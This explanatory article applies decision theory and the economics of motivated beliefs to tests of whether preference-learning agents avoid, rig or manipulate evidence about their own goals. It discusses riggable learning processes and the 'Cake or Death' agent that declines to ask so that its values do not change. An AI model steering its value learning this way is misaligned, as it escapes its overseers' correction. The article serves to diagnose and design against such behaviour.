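# How to tell whether a preference-learning agent will steer the evidence about its own goals: tests from the economics of motivated beliefs

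## Preference-learning agents and why free information should not hurt

A preference-learning agent is an artificial agent that infers from evidence which goal it should pursue, and acts on that inference while still learning. The goal is a reward function, a rule that scores outcomes or whole histories of events. The evidence comes from what people say, what they choose and how they rate the agent's work. The agent can often influence which evidence it receives, since it may decide whether, when and whom to ask.

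That influence makes evidence management possible, which means avoiding, distorting or manufacturing evidence because of what it would lead the agent to believe or want. Economists have studied people in a similar position since the 1980s. Some people at risk of a disease refuse the test for it, while others forget bad news or do things mainly to think well of themselves. The economists' models concern people, and applying them to machines requires further argument, but the same benchmark serves for both. It is the theorem of decision theory that, under stated conditions, free evidence cannot lower a rational agent's expected utility. An agent that gives something up to avoid free evidence must therefore violate at least one of those conditions, and most of the diagnosis is finding out which.

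### Learning a goal from people

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) defines a reward function as a map from complete histories to real numbers. A history is the full sequence of the agent's actions and the observations that follow them. Good reward functions are hard to write by hand. Designers usually start with a plausible proxy, see the agent score highly on it through unintended behaviour, and add requirements until the next failure appears.

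The agent can instead learn the reward function from people. In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent observes someone's behaviour and infers which reward function would explain it. Other methods ask a person to compare two samples of the agent's behaviour, or to rate one, and then fit a reward function to these judgments. The simplest method is to ask a question and take the answer. Armstrong and colleagues describe all such methods as learning processes. A learning process takes a complete history and assigns a probability to each candidate reward function.

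Engineers usually gather the evidence and fit the reward function before the agent starts to pursue it. An agent trained this way has little chance to shape the evidence for its own ends. Armstrong and colleagues study agents that learn and act at the same time, which they call a "one life" approach. Such an agent can optimise the person's feedback like anything else in its environment.

Armstrong and colleagues use the running example of a child who asks a parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and who adopts whichever goal the parent names. Becoming a banker is easier, so that goal is worth 10 to a child who adopts it, while becoming a doctor is worth 1. If the parents are certain to agree, asking either of them reveals a fact that was already settled, and the child learns much as a Bayesian would. If the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child chooses a career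 by choosing whom to ask, and they call the learning process riggable.

### The free-information theorem

The statistician I. J. Good published the theorem in 1967. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds an earlier version of the argument in a 1931 article by Hosiasson. Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, reconstructs another from two manuscript pages that Frank Ramsey wrote in the 1920s.

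The theorem compares two plans: act now, or look at a free signal and then act. To see why the second can never have the lower expected value, write p for the agent's belief, meaning its probabilities for the candidate reward functions R, and u(a, R) for the payoff of action a if R is the right one. The expected value of a is the sum of p(R) × u(a, R) over all R. Plotted against p this gives a straight line, because the probabilities enter only as weights. The agent takes the best action available, so the value of holding belief p is

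V(p) = max over a of Σ p(R) u(a, R).

V is the upper edge of a set of straight lines, so it can only bend upwards. It is therefore convex, which means its value at an average of two beliefs never exceeds the average of its values at those two beliefs.

Now let a signal move the belief from p to p′. The agent cannot know beforehand where p′ will land. But if it updates by Bayes' rule, the average of the possible landing points is p itself, since the probability of each signal times the probability of R given that signal, summed over the signals, is just the probability of R. (An agent that expected to become more confident of R tomorrow would have reason to be more confident today.) Jensen's inequality, a standard fact about convex functions, completes the proof:

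E[V(p′)] ≥ V(E[p′]) = V(p).

The left side is the expected value of looking at the signal before acting, and the right side is the value of acting at once. The two sides are equal only when the same action is best whatever the signal is.

*Informational Substitutes* (2017) shows that every decision problem has a value function that is convex in beliefs, and that every convex function of beliefs is the value function of some decision problem. So if the value an agent gets from its beliefs is not convex everywhere, the agent is doing something other than choosing actions for their results.

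An agent is booking a journey for a traveller who cares about either speed or cost. It assigns a probability of 0.6 to the traveller caring about speed. A flight is worth 10 to a traveller who wants speed and 0 to one who wants to save money. For a coach these values are reversed, and a train is worth 7 to either. If the agent books now, the expected value is 6 for the flight, 4 for the coach and 7 for the train, so it books the train. Now suppose it can ask the traveller first, without lowering the value of any option.

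| How often the answer is right | Belief in speed after hearing "speed" | Belief in speed after hearing "cost" | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| No question asked | 0.60 (no answer) | 0.60 (no answer) | 7 |
| 60% | 0.69 | 0.50 | 7 |
| 80% | 0.86 | 0.27 | 8 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 10 |

A truthful answer raises the expected value from 7 to 10, because the agent can then book whichever of the flight or the coach the traveller prefers. If the answer is right only 60% of the time, the train remains the best booking whatever the traveller says, so asking is useless but does no harm. In every row, the agent's beliefs after the reply, weighted by how likely each reply is, average 0.6.

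### Ranking one signal against another

The answers in the table can be ranked. Someone with the 80% answer could produce the 60% answer by reversing a random third of the replies, without knowing what the traveller wants. A noisier signal that can be made from another in this way is called a garbling of it.

*The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) presents the statistician's result from the early 1950s that three conditions on a pair of signals are equivalent. The first is that the worse signal is a garbling of the better one. The second is that any strategy a decision-maker could carry out with the worse signal is also available with the better one. The third is that every Bayesian decision-maker, whatever their prior and possible losses, likes the better signal at least as much. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022)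 includes a proof that if one signal is not a garbling of another, the first is strictly more useful than the second for some prior and some decision problem.

The ranking is only partial. If the traveller might want speed, savings or comfort, one question could settle whether she wants speed and another whether she wants comfort. Neither answer is a garbling of the other, and which is worth more depends on the bookings available.

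Blackwell's theorem offers a cleaner test of a learning agent than Good's. The examiner lets the agent choose between a signal and a garbled copy of it, both free. Choosing the copy once proves little, since the two may be equally useful for the task. But if the agent gives up some reward to get the copy, no prior and no ordinary task can explain the choice. This test is an inference from the theorem, which Blackwell developed to compare statistical experiments.

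### The conditions

London and Mohseni's *Learning the Value of Value Learning* (2025) lists the conditions for Good's result: the information is free, the facts at issue do not depend on the agent's acts, the agent is consistent over time, and its priors are proper and countably additive.

An observation that requires no payment is still not free if making it destroys something the agent needs. Skyrms recalls an Abbott and Costello film in which Costello must keep a match dry until a crucial moment. When asked if he is sure it is dry, he says he lit it a little while ago to check. Lighting the match showed that it had been dry but also used it up, so the information was no longer useful.

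Independence between acts and facts is harder to define, because it depends on how the agent evaluates its acts. Good used Leonard Savage's decision theory, which keeps acts separate from states of the world. Richard Jeffrey's theory instead ranks an act by how good things are likely to be given that the agent performs it, and Skyrms uses a variant of Newcomb's problem to show that Good's theorem then fails. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in an opaque box if she foresaw that you would take only that box, and nothing if she foresaw that you would also take a second box containing a thousand dollars. She offers you a free look inside the opaque box before you choose. If you follow Jeffrey's theory, you will presumably refuse, reasoning that after looking you would take both boxes whatever you saw, and that taking both would be a sign that the opaque box is empty.

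Consistency over time requires an agent to expect that it will update properly on the evidence and then choose by the preferences it has now. In Skyrms's examples, a prisoner fails the first requirement because he is about to receive a mindworm that will make him believe the opposite of whatever he observes, and a compulsive loser fails the second because he updates correctly and then picks the worst act. Skyrms also shows that the evidence need not be a statement the agent could write down. An agent meets the first requirement if its probability for a claim now, on the supposition that it will later give that claim a probability of 0.9, is also 0.9. Ulysses does not meet it, because he expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are safe and does not regard that future conviction as evidence about the rocks. He is therefore right to block his crew's ears and have them bind him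 to the mast.

The condition on priors rarely matters in practice. A prior is proper if its probabilities sum to one, and countable additivity extends the usual addition rule to infinite lists of possibilities. An agent with a finite list of candidate reward functions and a single probability for each satisfies both requirements. London and Mohseni credit Kadane, Schervish and Seidenfeld with showing in 2008 that the theorem can also fail for agents whose beliefs are ranges of probability.

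One further assumption is easy to miss when the unknown is a goal. The theorem concerns information about something already fixed. Turner (2022), in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, proves the version that applies to reward functions. Let nature draw the true reward function R from a known distribution. An agent that never finds out which one it got can do no better than choose the single policy π with the highest average value. An agent that does find out can choose the best policy for each R separately. Since

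max over π of E[value of π under R] ≤ E[max over π of value of π under R],

learning the true reward function never has negative value. (London and Mohseni prove a related result for refining one's own values, given that one does not expect the refinement to move them in any particular direction.) Turner's proof needs the draw to be independent of the policy. The booking agent meets that requirement if the traveller already has a preference for the question to uncover. If she makes up her mind because of how the agent words the question, the inequality no longer compares the right things.

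### Why people turn free information down

In *The Economics of Motivated Beliefs*, Bénabou (2015) explains distorted beliefs the way economists explain any other good, by asking why people want them and how they get them.

On his account, people want them either to feel better or to perform better. Hope and self-esteem are pleasant and dread is not, so an expectation about the future can please or distress someone now, apart from its effect on any decision. Economists call this anticipatory utility. As for performance, a person who knows that she tends to give up when a task becomes unpleasant may be better off overrating its rewards, because the inflated belief keeps her working. Confidence also helps to persuade others.

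Bénabou groups the ways people come to hold such beliefs into willful blindness, reality denial and self-signalling, and illustrates them with examples from illness. Someone who fears a diagnosis can decline the test, which is willful blindness. If symptoms accumulate anyway, he can explain them away and go on believing that the risk is small, which is reality denial. He can also self-signal by pushing himself through strenuous, even dangerous, activities and taking his success as proof that nothing is wrong, although he chose those activities partly to get that proof.

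Bénabou and Tirole (2016), in *Mindful Economics*, propose three marks that distinguish motivated errors from ordinary ones. First, motivated errors have a direction, which changes with what would be useful: a student who would slack if she felt talented may play her talent down. Second, intelligence does not prevent them. Bénabou and Tirole cite experiments by Kahan and colleagues in which the people who scored highest on tests of reflection and numeracy were the least prone to self-serving mistakes on neutral questions but the most prone to them on ideologically charged ones, such as climate change and gun control. Third, people defend motivated beliefs with anger. Anger has no obvious counterpart in a reward learner, but the other two marks carry over from humans, at least as a working hypothesis. If an agent's mistakes about its goal favour whichever goal is easier to satisfy, and if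 they grow as the agent becomes more capable, limited computing power is a poor explanation for them.

### The Huntington's disease study

The best-documented case of people refusing decisive information concerns Huntington's disease, a degenerative brain disorder that typically begins around age 40. A child of an affected parent has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation, and everyone who inherits it eventually develops the disease. Since 1993, a test has been able to show with certainty whether someone has the mutation. There is no cure, but the result matters for deciding when to have children, when to retire and what to do with one's money.

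*Optimal Expectations and Limited Medical Testing* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2013) uses records of 1,001 people in the United States and Canada who were at risk of Huntington's disease and had not taken the genetic test when they enrolled. Over about ten years, clinicians examined them for signs of the disease and recorded how confident they were that it had begun, but did not share these ratings with the participants. The participants estimated, from 0 to 100, their own chance of carrying the mutation.

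About 7% took the test during the study, and about 5% did so before noticing any symptoms. The laboratory fee was 200 to 300 dollars. Asked at enrolment why they had not been tested, 20% of participants named financial cost as an important reason, 8% named the time involved, and 60% said they preferred to live with the uncertainty.

Their estimates barely changed with the evidence. Participants with few symptoms put their risk at about 40% on average, and the average estimate rose to just over 50% as the risk implied by the symptoms approached 100%. Of the untested people whose signs the clinicians considered unmistakable, 11% reported no chance of carrying the mutation.

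They also acted on those estimates. People who knew that they had the mutation were more than twice as likely to retire as people who knew that they did not, and much more likely to make major changes to their finances. Oster and colleagues found that untested people behaved like those who were free of the disease, although one would expect them to fall somewhere between the two groups. Even untested people whose symptoms implied a risk above 90% behaved this way in decisions about pregnancy, divorce, money and leisure. Only their retirement decisions showed some adjustment.

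Oster and colleagues think ordinary costs cannot explain all this. Testing was only slightly more common in Canada, where a positive result does not threaten anyone's health insurance, than in the United States (about 7% against 5%). And someone at 90% risk could rationally live as though healthy only if wrongly living as though ill were at least nine times as bad as wrongly living as though healthy. However, part of the gap between participants' symptoms and their estimates may be neurological, especially among those already ill. Klinowski and Paulsen (2013), in *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease*, point out that the disease damages brain regions involved in noticing one's own deficits, and that patients who misjudge their own abilities can still judge other people's accurately. Impaired awareness explains the low rate of testing less well, because people also avoid results for conditions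 that leave self-awareness intact. In a Malawi study that Oster and colleagues cite, 20% of participants did not collect their HIV results even though they would have been paid to do so.

### Four ways the proof can fail

Avoiding free evidence suggests that a step in the proof fails for the agent. The four main candidates involve the agent's payoff, its learning, its later choices and the people around it, and an agent could be checked for them in that order. Armstrong and colleagues derive the learning problem for machines. Applying economists' accounts of the other three to machines is an inference.

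In the proof, a belief has value only through the action it leads to, but a belief may also be rewarding in itself. Suppose the booking agent also receives 10 points whenever its probability for speed is at least one half. Acting now is then worth 17, from the train plus the bonus. Asking for a truthful answer is worth 16, because the agent would keep the bonus only six times in ten. The agent therefore does better by not asking, for much the same reason that a patient who would rather keep hoping might not ask for a diagnosis.

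The agent's expected future belief may differ from its present one. Suppose that the agent can consult a source that always answers "cost", and that its learning process treats the answer as true. After consulting the source, the agent will book the coach, which is worth 4 under its present belief but 10 under the reward function it ends up with. If the agent's design scores it by the goal it finally holds, it has a reason to consult a source that can teach it nothing. Denial of the kind seen in the Huntington's study also makes expected belief drift, since someone who accepts good news and discounts bad news can expect to grow more optimistic whatever the truth is.

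An agent's later choices may follow different preferences from its present ones. If a future version of the agent will book the flight whatever the answer, asking has an expected value of 6, and the present agent should book the train while it still can. Bénabou's motive of performing better is an example of this problem, since a person with that motive shields herself from discouraging news because she does not trust what she would do on hearing it.

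Free information can leave people worse off when others react to it. London and Mohseni trace this point to the economist Jack Hirshleifer, who showed it in 1971. Suppose the ticket seller notices the agent's question and raises every fare, so that each booking is worth 5 less. Asking and getting a truthful answer now yields 5, while not asking yields 7. For a preference-learning agent, the people who react may include the traveller herself, who can answer differently, or come to want something different, because of what the agent did.

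## Does holding a belief pay the agent in itself?

A bonus for believing that the traveller probably wants speed stopped the booking agent from asking a free question. To find such a bonus in a real design, an examiner can write down the quantity that the agent maximises and look for every place where the agent's beliefs appear in it. Beliefs may only weight the payoffs, as in Good's theorem. If the payoff also depends on the belief itself, just as it depends on whether the traveller arrives on time, free information can do harm.

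### Payoffs that depend on belief

The payoff is u(a, R) in an ordinary decision problem and u(a, R, p) in a psychological one, where p is the agent's belief when it acts. Deimen and Rivera Mora (2026), in *Blackwell Monotonicity and Motivated Reasoning*, treat the ordinary problem as the special case in which changing p alone doesn't change the payoff. The idea that payoffs can depend directly on beliefs comes from game theory. Battigalli and Dufwenberg (2009), in *Dynamic psychological games*, credit it to a 1989 article by Geanakoplos, Pearce and Stacchetti, who argued that traditional game theory is poorly suited to players whose motives depend directly on beliefs, such as people who care what others think of them.

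We can apply the definition as a test by holding the action and the true reward function fixed, changing the belief, and checking whether the payoff changes. Without the bonus, booking a flight for a traveller who wants speed gives the agent a payoff of 10, however sure it was that the traveller wanted speed. With the bonus, the payoff is 20 if the agent thought this was at least 50% likely, and 10 otherwise.

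Reading the formula is not always enough. A reward function scores whole histories, including the observations from which the agent computes its beliefs. A designer could therefore put a bonus for belief inside the reward function, perhaps without noticing, and the formula would still look ordinary. The examiner can look for two histories that end with the same result for the traveller and differ only in what the agent learned on the way. If their scores differ by more than the cost and nuisance of asking, the agent has a stake in what it believes. (This check is an inference from the definition of a reward function.)

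### Hope and dread

Anticipatory utility is the belief-dependent payoff that economists have studied most. *Psychological Expected Utility Theory and Anticipatory Feelings* (Caplin and Leahy, 2001) extended expected utility theory to people who have feelings about an outcome before they know it, and showed that such feelings can make choices inconsistent over time. *Health anxiety and patient behavior* (Kőszegi, 2003) applied the idea to a patient whose utility depends on her beliefs about her health in the next period. In this model, anxiety can lead her to avoid the doctor or other easily available information. However, she never avoids the doctor when her problems are small and, under regularity conditions, she never picks a bad doctor in order to learn less.

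Strong feelings about the future are not enough to make a person avoid information about it. In Bénabou's model, a person waiting for an outcome receives a flow of pleasure or distress equal to s times her expected future welfare, where s measures how much the prospect affects her. Suppose her welfare will be 1 if she is healthy and 0 if she is ill, nothing she does can change it, and p is her probability of being healthy. Her anticipation is then worth s × p. A medical test will raise or lower p, but if she is Bayesian, the expected change in p is zero, and so is the expected change in her anticipation. She is therefore indifferent to the test, however large s is. She would refuse it only if the value she gets from her belief were not linear in p.

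### The curvature condition

Lipnowski and Mathevet (2015), in *Disclosure to a Psychological Audience*, prove the general result, which depends on how a person's payoff varies with her belief when her action is held fixed. If the curve of payoff against belief is concave (bends downwards) for every action, she dislikes information for its own sake. If the curve is convex, she likes information, and if it is straight, she is indifferent.

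Whether she wants information also depends on what she can do with it. Lipnowski and Mathevet describe a job candidate who could find out, five minutes before a talk, whether his slides contain embarrassing typos. He may prefer not to know if he doesn't have his laptop, because bad news would only make him self-conscious. If he has the laptop, he can correct the slides, so he wants to know even though he dislikes bad news just as much.

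Often the payoff splits into two parts: a direct value w(p) from holding the belief, and the value V(p) of the best decision under that belief. The agent then refuses a free signal exactly when

w(p) − E[w(p′)] > E[V(p′)] − V(p),

where p′ is the belief after the signal. The left side is the average loss in direct value and the right side is the average gain from deciding better. For a Bayesian the right side is never negative, because V is convex. If w is convex or straight, the left side is zero or less and the agent has no reason to refuse. If w is concave, it refuses when the loss outweighs the gain.

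Suppose a patient thinks she has a 0.25 chance of being healthy and can do nothing about it. She can have no test, a weak test that will move her belief to 0.16 or 0.36, or a conclusive test. The table shows the average direct value of her belief in each case, for three possible shapes of w.

| Direct value of belief | No test | Weak test | Conclusive test |
|---|---|---|---|
| √p (concave) | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.25 |
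| p (straight) | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| p² (convex) | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.25 |

With the square root, even a small chance of health gives her a sizeable payoff. The conclusive test replaces a sure payoff of 0.5 with a one-in-four chance of 1 and a three-in-four chance of 0, so her average falls to 0.25. She would take it only if knowing the result led to decisions that raised her payoff by more than 0.25. The weak test lowers her average by only 0.01, so she would choose it if she had to take one of the two. An agent with a payoff like hers would fail the test based on Blackwell's theorem, since it would give up reward to receive a garbled copy of a signal instead of the original.

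Lipnowski and Mathevet also work out a case in which the information is useful. A person guesses whether a quantity is 0 or 1. She may name any number from 0 to 1, and she loses the square of her error. If she believes the quantity is 1 with probability p, her best guess is p and her expected loss is p(1 − p), the variance of her belief. She also enjoys suspense, which adds k times that variance, so her total payoff is (k − 1) × p(1 − p). The variance is concave in p, so the total is convex if k is between 0 and 1. In that case she wants the information because it improves her guess, even though she dislikes it for its own sake. She avoids it only when k exceeds 1.

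Some payoffs from belief have different curvature at different probabilities. The booking agent's bonus jumps at a probability of one half. At its current belief of 0.6, the agent can only lose the bonus by asking. At 0.4, it would have no bonus to lose, and a truthful answer would give it a 40% chance of gaining one, so it would want the answer even if the booking were already settled. An examiner who tested the agent only at 0.4 would see it seek the answer and miss its incentive to avoid asking at 0.6.

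Concavity accounts for part of the Huntington's disease evidence. A person has a reason to decline the genetic test if losing a last small hope would be far worse for her than a modest rise in risk. But a Bayesian patient would still raise her estimate of her risk as her symptoms accumulated, and most participants' estimates barely moved. To explain that, economists use models in which people can partly choose what they believe.

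### The standard learner

Armstrong and colleagues define the value of a policy π, for an agent that learns its reward function while acting, as

Σ over h of P(h | π) × Σ over R of P(R | h) R(h),

where h runs over complete histories. The inner sum scores a single history. It takes the probability that the learning process assigns to each reward function after that history, multiplies it by what that reward function gives the history, and adds up the products. Beliefs enter only as weights, so unless the designer has hidden a bonus inside R, the objective contains no payoff for belief.

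Armstrong and colleagues tested such agents in a grid version of their career-advice example. The agent can collect money, worth 10 if its goal is to be a banker, or a stethoscope, worth 1 if its goal is to be a doctor. Leave aside the cost of moving, and let p be the agent's probability for "banker". The money is worth 10p and the stethoscope 1 − p, so the agent's best available value is

V(p) = max(10p, 1 − p).

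These two straight lines cross at p = 1/11. V falls from 1 to 0.91 at that point and then rises to 10, so it is convex, as in the proof of Good's theorem.

At p = 0.5 the money is worth 5, while an agent that first learns the truth can expect 5.5. Each move carries a penalty of 0.1. Going to the nearer parent and then to the right object takes three moves, and going straight to the money takes one. In the version where the parents always agree and either answer is equally likely, the agent learned to ask first, which gave it an expected 5.2 instead of 4.9. So a standard learner will accept a penalty to get evidence that improves its choice.

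A standard learner therefore never avoids evidence because of curvature, as long as it updates its beliefs as a Bayesian would. Armstrong and colleagues' agent did not update this way when both parents were certain to say "doctor". It went for the money without asking, although its objective was the same and still included no reward for belief. Its learning process kept the two goals at even odds until it asked, so not asking let it put off a change in its values that it fully expected. Any avoidance by a standard learner must come from a failure of this sort, from a conflict with its own later choices, or from other people's reactions.

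An examiner can test separately for a belief-dependent payoff by removing every use for the information. Suppose the agent has booked the train, which is worth 7 to either kind of traveller, and it cannot change the booking and has no further decisions to make. Someone offers to tell it whether the traveller cares about speed or cost. For a standard learner V is flat at 7, so the agent should give up nothing to hear or avoid the answer, even if its learning process drifts. If it does give something up, it probably has a stake in the belief itself, and whether it does so to hear the answer or to avoid it shows which way V curves around its present belief. The test works only if the agent expects no later task where the answer would be useful, and if nobody will react to its having heard it. The test follows from a distinction Lipnowski and Mathevet draw for people, but applying it to machines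 is an inference.

### Terms a designer might add

Designers have reasons to reward or penalise a learner's beliefs. Whether this makes the learner avoid evidence depends on the form of the term they add to its reward. The theorems below come from work on people, and applying them to reward learners is again an inference.

A designer who penalises uncertainty about the goal, hoping that the agent will settle the matter early, risks making it ask too many questions. Lipnowski and Mathevet's simplest example is a person who cares only about being certain, so her payoff is minus the variance of her belief. Variance is greatest at a belief of one half and zero at either extreme, which makes her payoff convex, and she wants all the information she can get. If the booking agent loses 10 times the variance, its present belief of 0.6 lowers its payoff by 2.4. A truthful answer would remove that loss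 and improve the booking by 3, so the agent would give up as much as 5.4 for an answer worth 3 to the traveller. It would even give up about 0.09 for the answer that is right only 60% of the time, although that answer never changes the booking.

A cautious agent behaves much the same way. Suppose it scores each action by its average reward minus a multiple of how much that reward varies across the candidate goals. For any given action, this score is convex in the agent's belief, which means the agent likes information for its own sake. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that anyone with this trait also likes information overall. They reach the same conclusion for people with what economists call multiplier preferences, who do not fully trust their own probabilities and guard against nearby alternatives. Full information leaves such people with no doubt to guard against. But Lipnowski and Mathevet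 also note that other kinds of aversion to unknown odds can lead people to reject free information, so a designer cannot assume that every cautious rule is safe.

Rewarding uncertainty is riskier. A designer might do so because an agent that is unsure of its goal has a reason to keep consulting people, but the bonus would also give it a reason to stop. If the booking agent earns b times the variance of its belief, it refuses a truthful answer whenever b exceeds 12.5, because the lost bonus is then worth more than the better booking. It refuses the 60% answer at any positive b, because that answer has no practical use to offset the loss.

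Another possible term penalises the agent for moving away from its initial estimate, as a guard against erratic learning. Lipnowski and Mathevet study the human version, a politician who loses reputation when she departs from the beliefs she campaigned on. If the loss is proportional to the distance moved, she does best to seek either full information or none, and she switches from full to none when the loss per unit passes a threshold. To see why, suppose the booking agent loses 5 points for each unit by which its probability moves. A truthful answer brings an average penalty of 2.4 points and improves the booking by 3, so the agent accepts it. An answer that is right 80% of the time brings an average penalty of 1.44 and improves the booking by only 1, so the agent turns it down. If the penalty is above 6.25 points per unit, the agent refuses the truthful answer as well.

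The value learner in Armstrong (2015), *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents*, has no extra desire to know its own values. It looks for information about them only to make better decisions, and if it could not affect the world, it would be indifferent to changes in its values. Armstrong thinks it may be advisable in practice to build an agent that actively seeks out its values, at least at first, but warns that this inevitably leads to situations in which the agent "fears" to learn something. For example, it may expect someone to contradict the people it has already consulted, which would make it unlearn some of its values.

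Whether an agent that wants to be certain of its goal will avoid contradictory evidence depends on how the designer defines the reward for certainty. If the reward rises as the variance of the agent's belief falls, a Bayesian agent never expects to lose by listening. Contradictory evidence may sometimes leave it less certain, but on average listening makes it more certain. Suppose instead that the agent earns 1 point for being at least 90% sure of its goal, and that it is already 92% sure. A second opinion would move it to 97% two times in three and to 82% otherwise. Listening lowers the expected bonus from 1 to about 0.67, so the agent would rather not hear the opinion. It would accept a conclusive answer, because it would keep the bonus whatever the answer was. Armstrong's warning therefore holds for threshold rewards like this one, and for agents that can predict which way their values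 will move. He adds that a designer who starts with a learner without these problems can estimate the effect of adding a desire to learn precisely and weigh it against the benefits.

### When a well-meaning adviser should hold back

Someone who cares about a person may do better to withhold information that can hurt her. Lipnowski and Mathevet study an adviser who wants only what is best for the listener, including her feelings, and who commits to a rule for what to say before learning the facts. Reporting only good news does not work, because the listener will infer from silence that the news is bad.

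The adviser should tell the listener everything if her overall value is convex in belief, and nothing if it is concave. The choice is harder when the listener dislikes information but has a use for it. Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that the adviser can then do as well as possible by only recommending an action. For example, a doctor can tell a patient to change her diet without telling her the probability that she is ill, because learning more than she needs to act well would distress her without helping her.

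An adviser still cannot turn every set of disclosures into recommendations that the listener will follow. Suppose she chooses between doing nothing, which is worth 0, and an act worth the variance of her belief minus 1/9. If the adviser's report will move her belief from 0.6 to either 0.1 or 0.9, she will do nothing in both cases, because the variance will be 0.09, which is less than 1/9. If the adviser replaces the report with the recommendation "do nothing", which is the same in both cases, she learns nothing. Her belief stays at 0.6, where the variance is 0.24, so she prefers to act. The theorem guarantees only that she will follow recommendations that come from a best rule.

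The best rule can include deliberate false alarms. In one of Lipnowski and Mathevet's examples, a patient dislikes medical news and would like treatment to match her condition, but no available treatment is strong enough for the worst cases. She therefore wants to hear good news, but not bad news that she can do little about. The doctor should advise aggressive treatment whenever she is ill, and sometimes when she is healthy, so that the advice is less alarming. Suppose she is equally likely to be ill or healthy, her distaste for information has half the weight of her need for it, and the strongest treatment provides 60% of what illness requires. Under their formula, the doctor then gives this advice to about 18% of healthy patients. The patient's expected payoff is −0.074 under this rule, only slightly better than the −0.080 she gets if the doctor always tells the truth, and it is −0.125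 if the doctor says nothing. If the strongest treatment provided at least 71% of what illness requires, always telling the truth would be best.

Lipnowski and Mathevet prove that, when there are only two possible states of the world, an adviser should tell less to a listener who dislikes information more. They give a counterexample with more than two states. A learning agent usually has many candidate goals, so a supervisor could not set the right amount of disclosure from a single measure of the agent's aversion to information.

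A supervisor also has less reason than a doctor to withhold information. Lipnowski and Mathevet's adviser spares the listener distress because that distress counts as a loss, whereas the traveller gains nothing when the booking agent keeps a bonus for its beliefs. If only the traveller's interests count, a truthful answer is worth giving whenever the agent will take it in and book accordingly. A recommendation alone would not hide the traveller's preference from the agent anyway, because the agent can infer from an instruction to book the flight that the traveller cares about speed.

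## Can the agent predict which way its values will move?

The central check on a preference-learning agent is whether its expected future belief about its goal equals its present belief, as Good's proof requires. This check matters most because a design can fail it even when its objective looks ordinary. A standard learner gains nothing from merely holding a belief, yet one agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained avoided an answer because it could predict how the answer would change its goal.

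### An agent that would rather not be told

Armstrong illustrates the failure with a thought experiment called "Cake or Death". An agent is unsure whether its goal is to bake cakes or to kill people, and gives each a probability of one half. It can bake one cake or cause three deaths. The cake goal gives 1 point per cake and the death goal gives 1 point per death, with no points for anything else. The agent can first ask a person which goal is right, and it will adopt whatever answer it gets. Its past observations make it certain that the answer would be "cake".

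If the agent asks, it will value only cake, bake one and score 1. If it doesn't ask, its probabilities stay even, and the best it can do is cause three deaths, which is worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. So it does not ask, and it would give up as much as 0.5 to avoid being told. If it could instead bake three cakes or cause one death, asking would score 3 and not asking 1.5. It would then sacrifice up to 1.5 to hear an answer that it already knew. (Armstrong also describes a simpler fault, in which the agent judges its later acts by its present values. This agent judges them by the values it will hold when it acts.)

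The agent can be certain of the answer and still be undecided about the goal, because its probabilities for its goals come from a rule that the designer wrote, and this rule changes them only when somebody actually answers. By contrast, someone who is certain that a reliable thermometer will read 30 degrees already believes that it is 30 degrees. The discussion under *Value learning* (2014), an earlier post on the same problem, includes the example of a child who knows that his mother would forbid him a cookie if he asked, so he takes it without asking, since she has not forbidden it yet. One participant objects that a confident prediction of "bad" should already count as evidence. It should, but the designer has to build that into the rule, because Bayes' theorem doesn't specify how a person's words bear on what an agent should value.

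### How much predictable change it takes

Good's proof shows exactly where the trouble enters. Let p be the agent's probability for the cake goal, so that its best available value is V(p) = max(p, 3(1 − p)), and let p′ be its probability after asking. The gain from asking splits into two parts:

E[V(p′)] − V(p) = (E[V(p′)] − V(E[p′])) + (V(E[p′]) − V(p)).

The first bracket is the value of the information, which is never negative. The second is the effect of drift, the part of the change the agent can predict. It is zero for a Bayesian learning about an ordinary fact, but for the agent in the thought experiment it can be positive or negative, depending on how likely the person is to say "cake".

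| Chance that the answer is "cake" | Value of the information | Effect of drift | Total gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | +1.5 | +1.5 |
| 25% | 0.25 | +0.75 | +1.0 |
| 50% | 0.5 | 0 | +0.5 |
| 75% | 0.75 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.3 | −0.6 | −0.3 |
| 100% | 0 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The agent refuses to ask only when the chance of "cake" exceeds 75%. At 60% it can already foresee a change that goes against it, but the information is worth more than the drift costs, so it asks anyway. An examiner who watched only whether the agent asked would find nothing wrong. The agent is also too keen to ask when the answer is likely to be "death": at 25% it would pay up to 1.0 for an answer whose information is worth 0.25. (This decomposition is an inference from Good's proof.)

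### Conservation of expected ethics

Armstrong's first remedy is to demand of values what Bayes' theorem already guarantees for facts. For every candidate reward function R and every action a,

E[P(R) after a] = P(R).

He calls this conservation of expected ethics. The agent can still learn, because asking can move its probability for cake from 0.5 to 0 or 1 if it considers the two answers equally likely. *Value learning* favors comparing actions with one another, since doing nothing is just another action. The condition then requires E[P(R) after a] to be the same for every action a. An agent that knows it would hear "cake" must therefore already value cake, whether or not it asks. It bakes one cake either way, so it has no reason to avoid asking.

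The condition works for plain statements about values, but Armstrong found that it fails for statements that mix values with facts. Suppose an agent gives even odds to two goals, each of which is to make a different thing. It can make three of one thing or one of the other. It doesn't yet know which is easier, but it will find out before it acts. It expects to make three of the easier thing and score 0.5 × 3 = 1.5. If a reliable source tells it that the moral option is the harder one, it will make one of that and score 1. It would therefore give up as much as 0.5 points to avoid hearing that statement.

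Yet the sentence favours neither goal. Cake is as likely to be hard as death is, so the probability of each goal stays at one half and expected ethics is conserved. An earlier version in *Value learning* has a larger proportional loss. In that version the agent gets one attempt, and it always succeeds at the easy task but succeeds at the hard task only one time in ten. The agent expects to score 0.275 before it hears the sentence. Afterwards it can expect at most 0.1, whatever else it learns.

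The sentence changes how the goals depend on the facts. Beforehand, the agent's probability for the cake goal, supposing that cake is easy, is 0.5. Afterwards it is 0. Armstrong therefore strengthens the condition to cover every fact h:

E[P(R | h) after a] = P(R | h),

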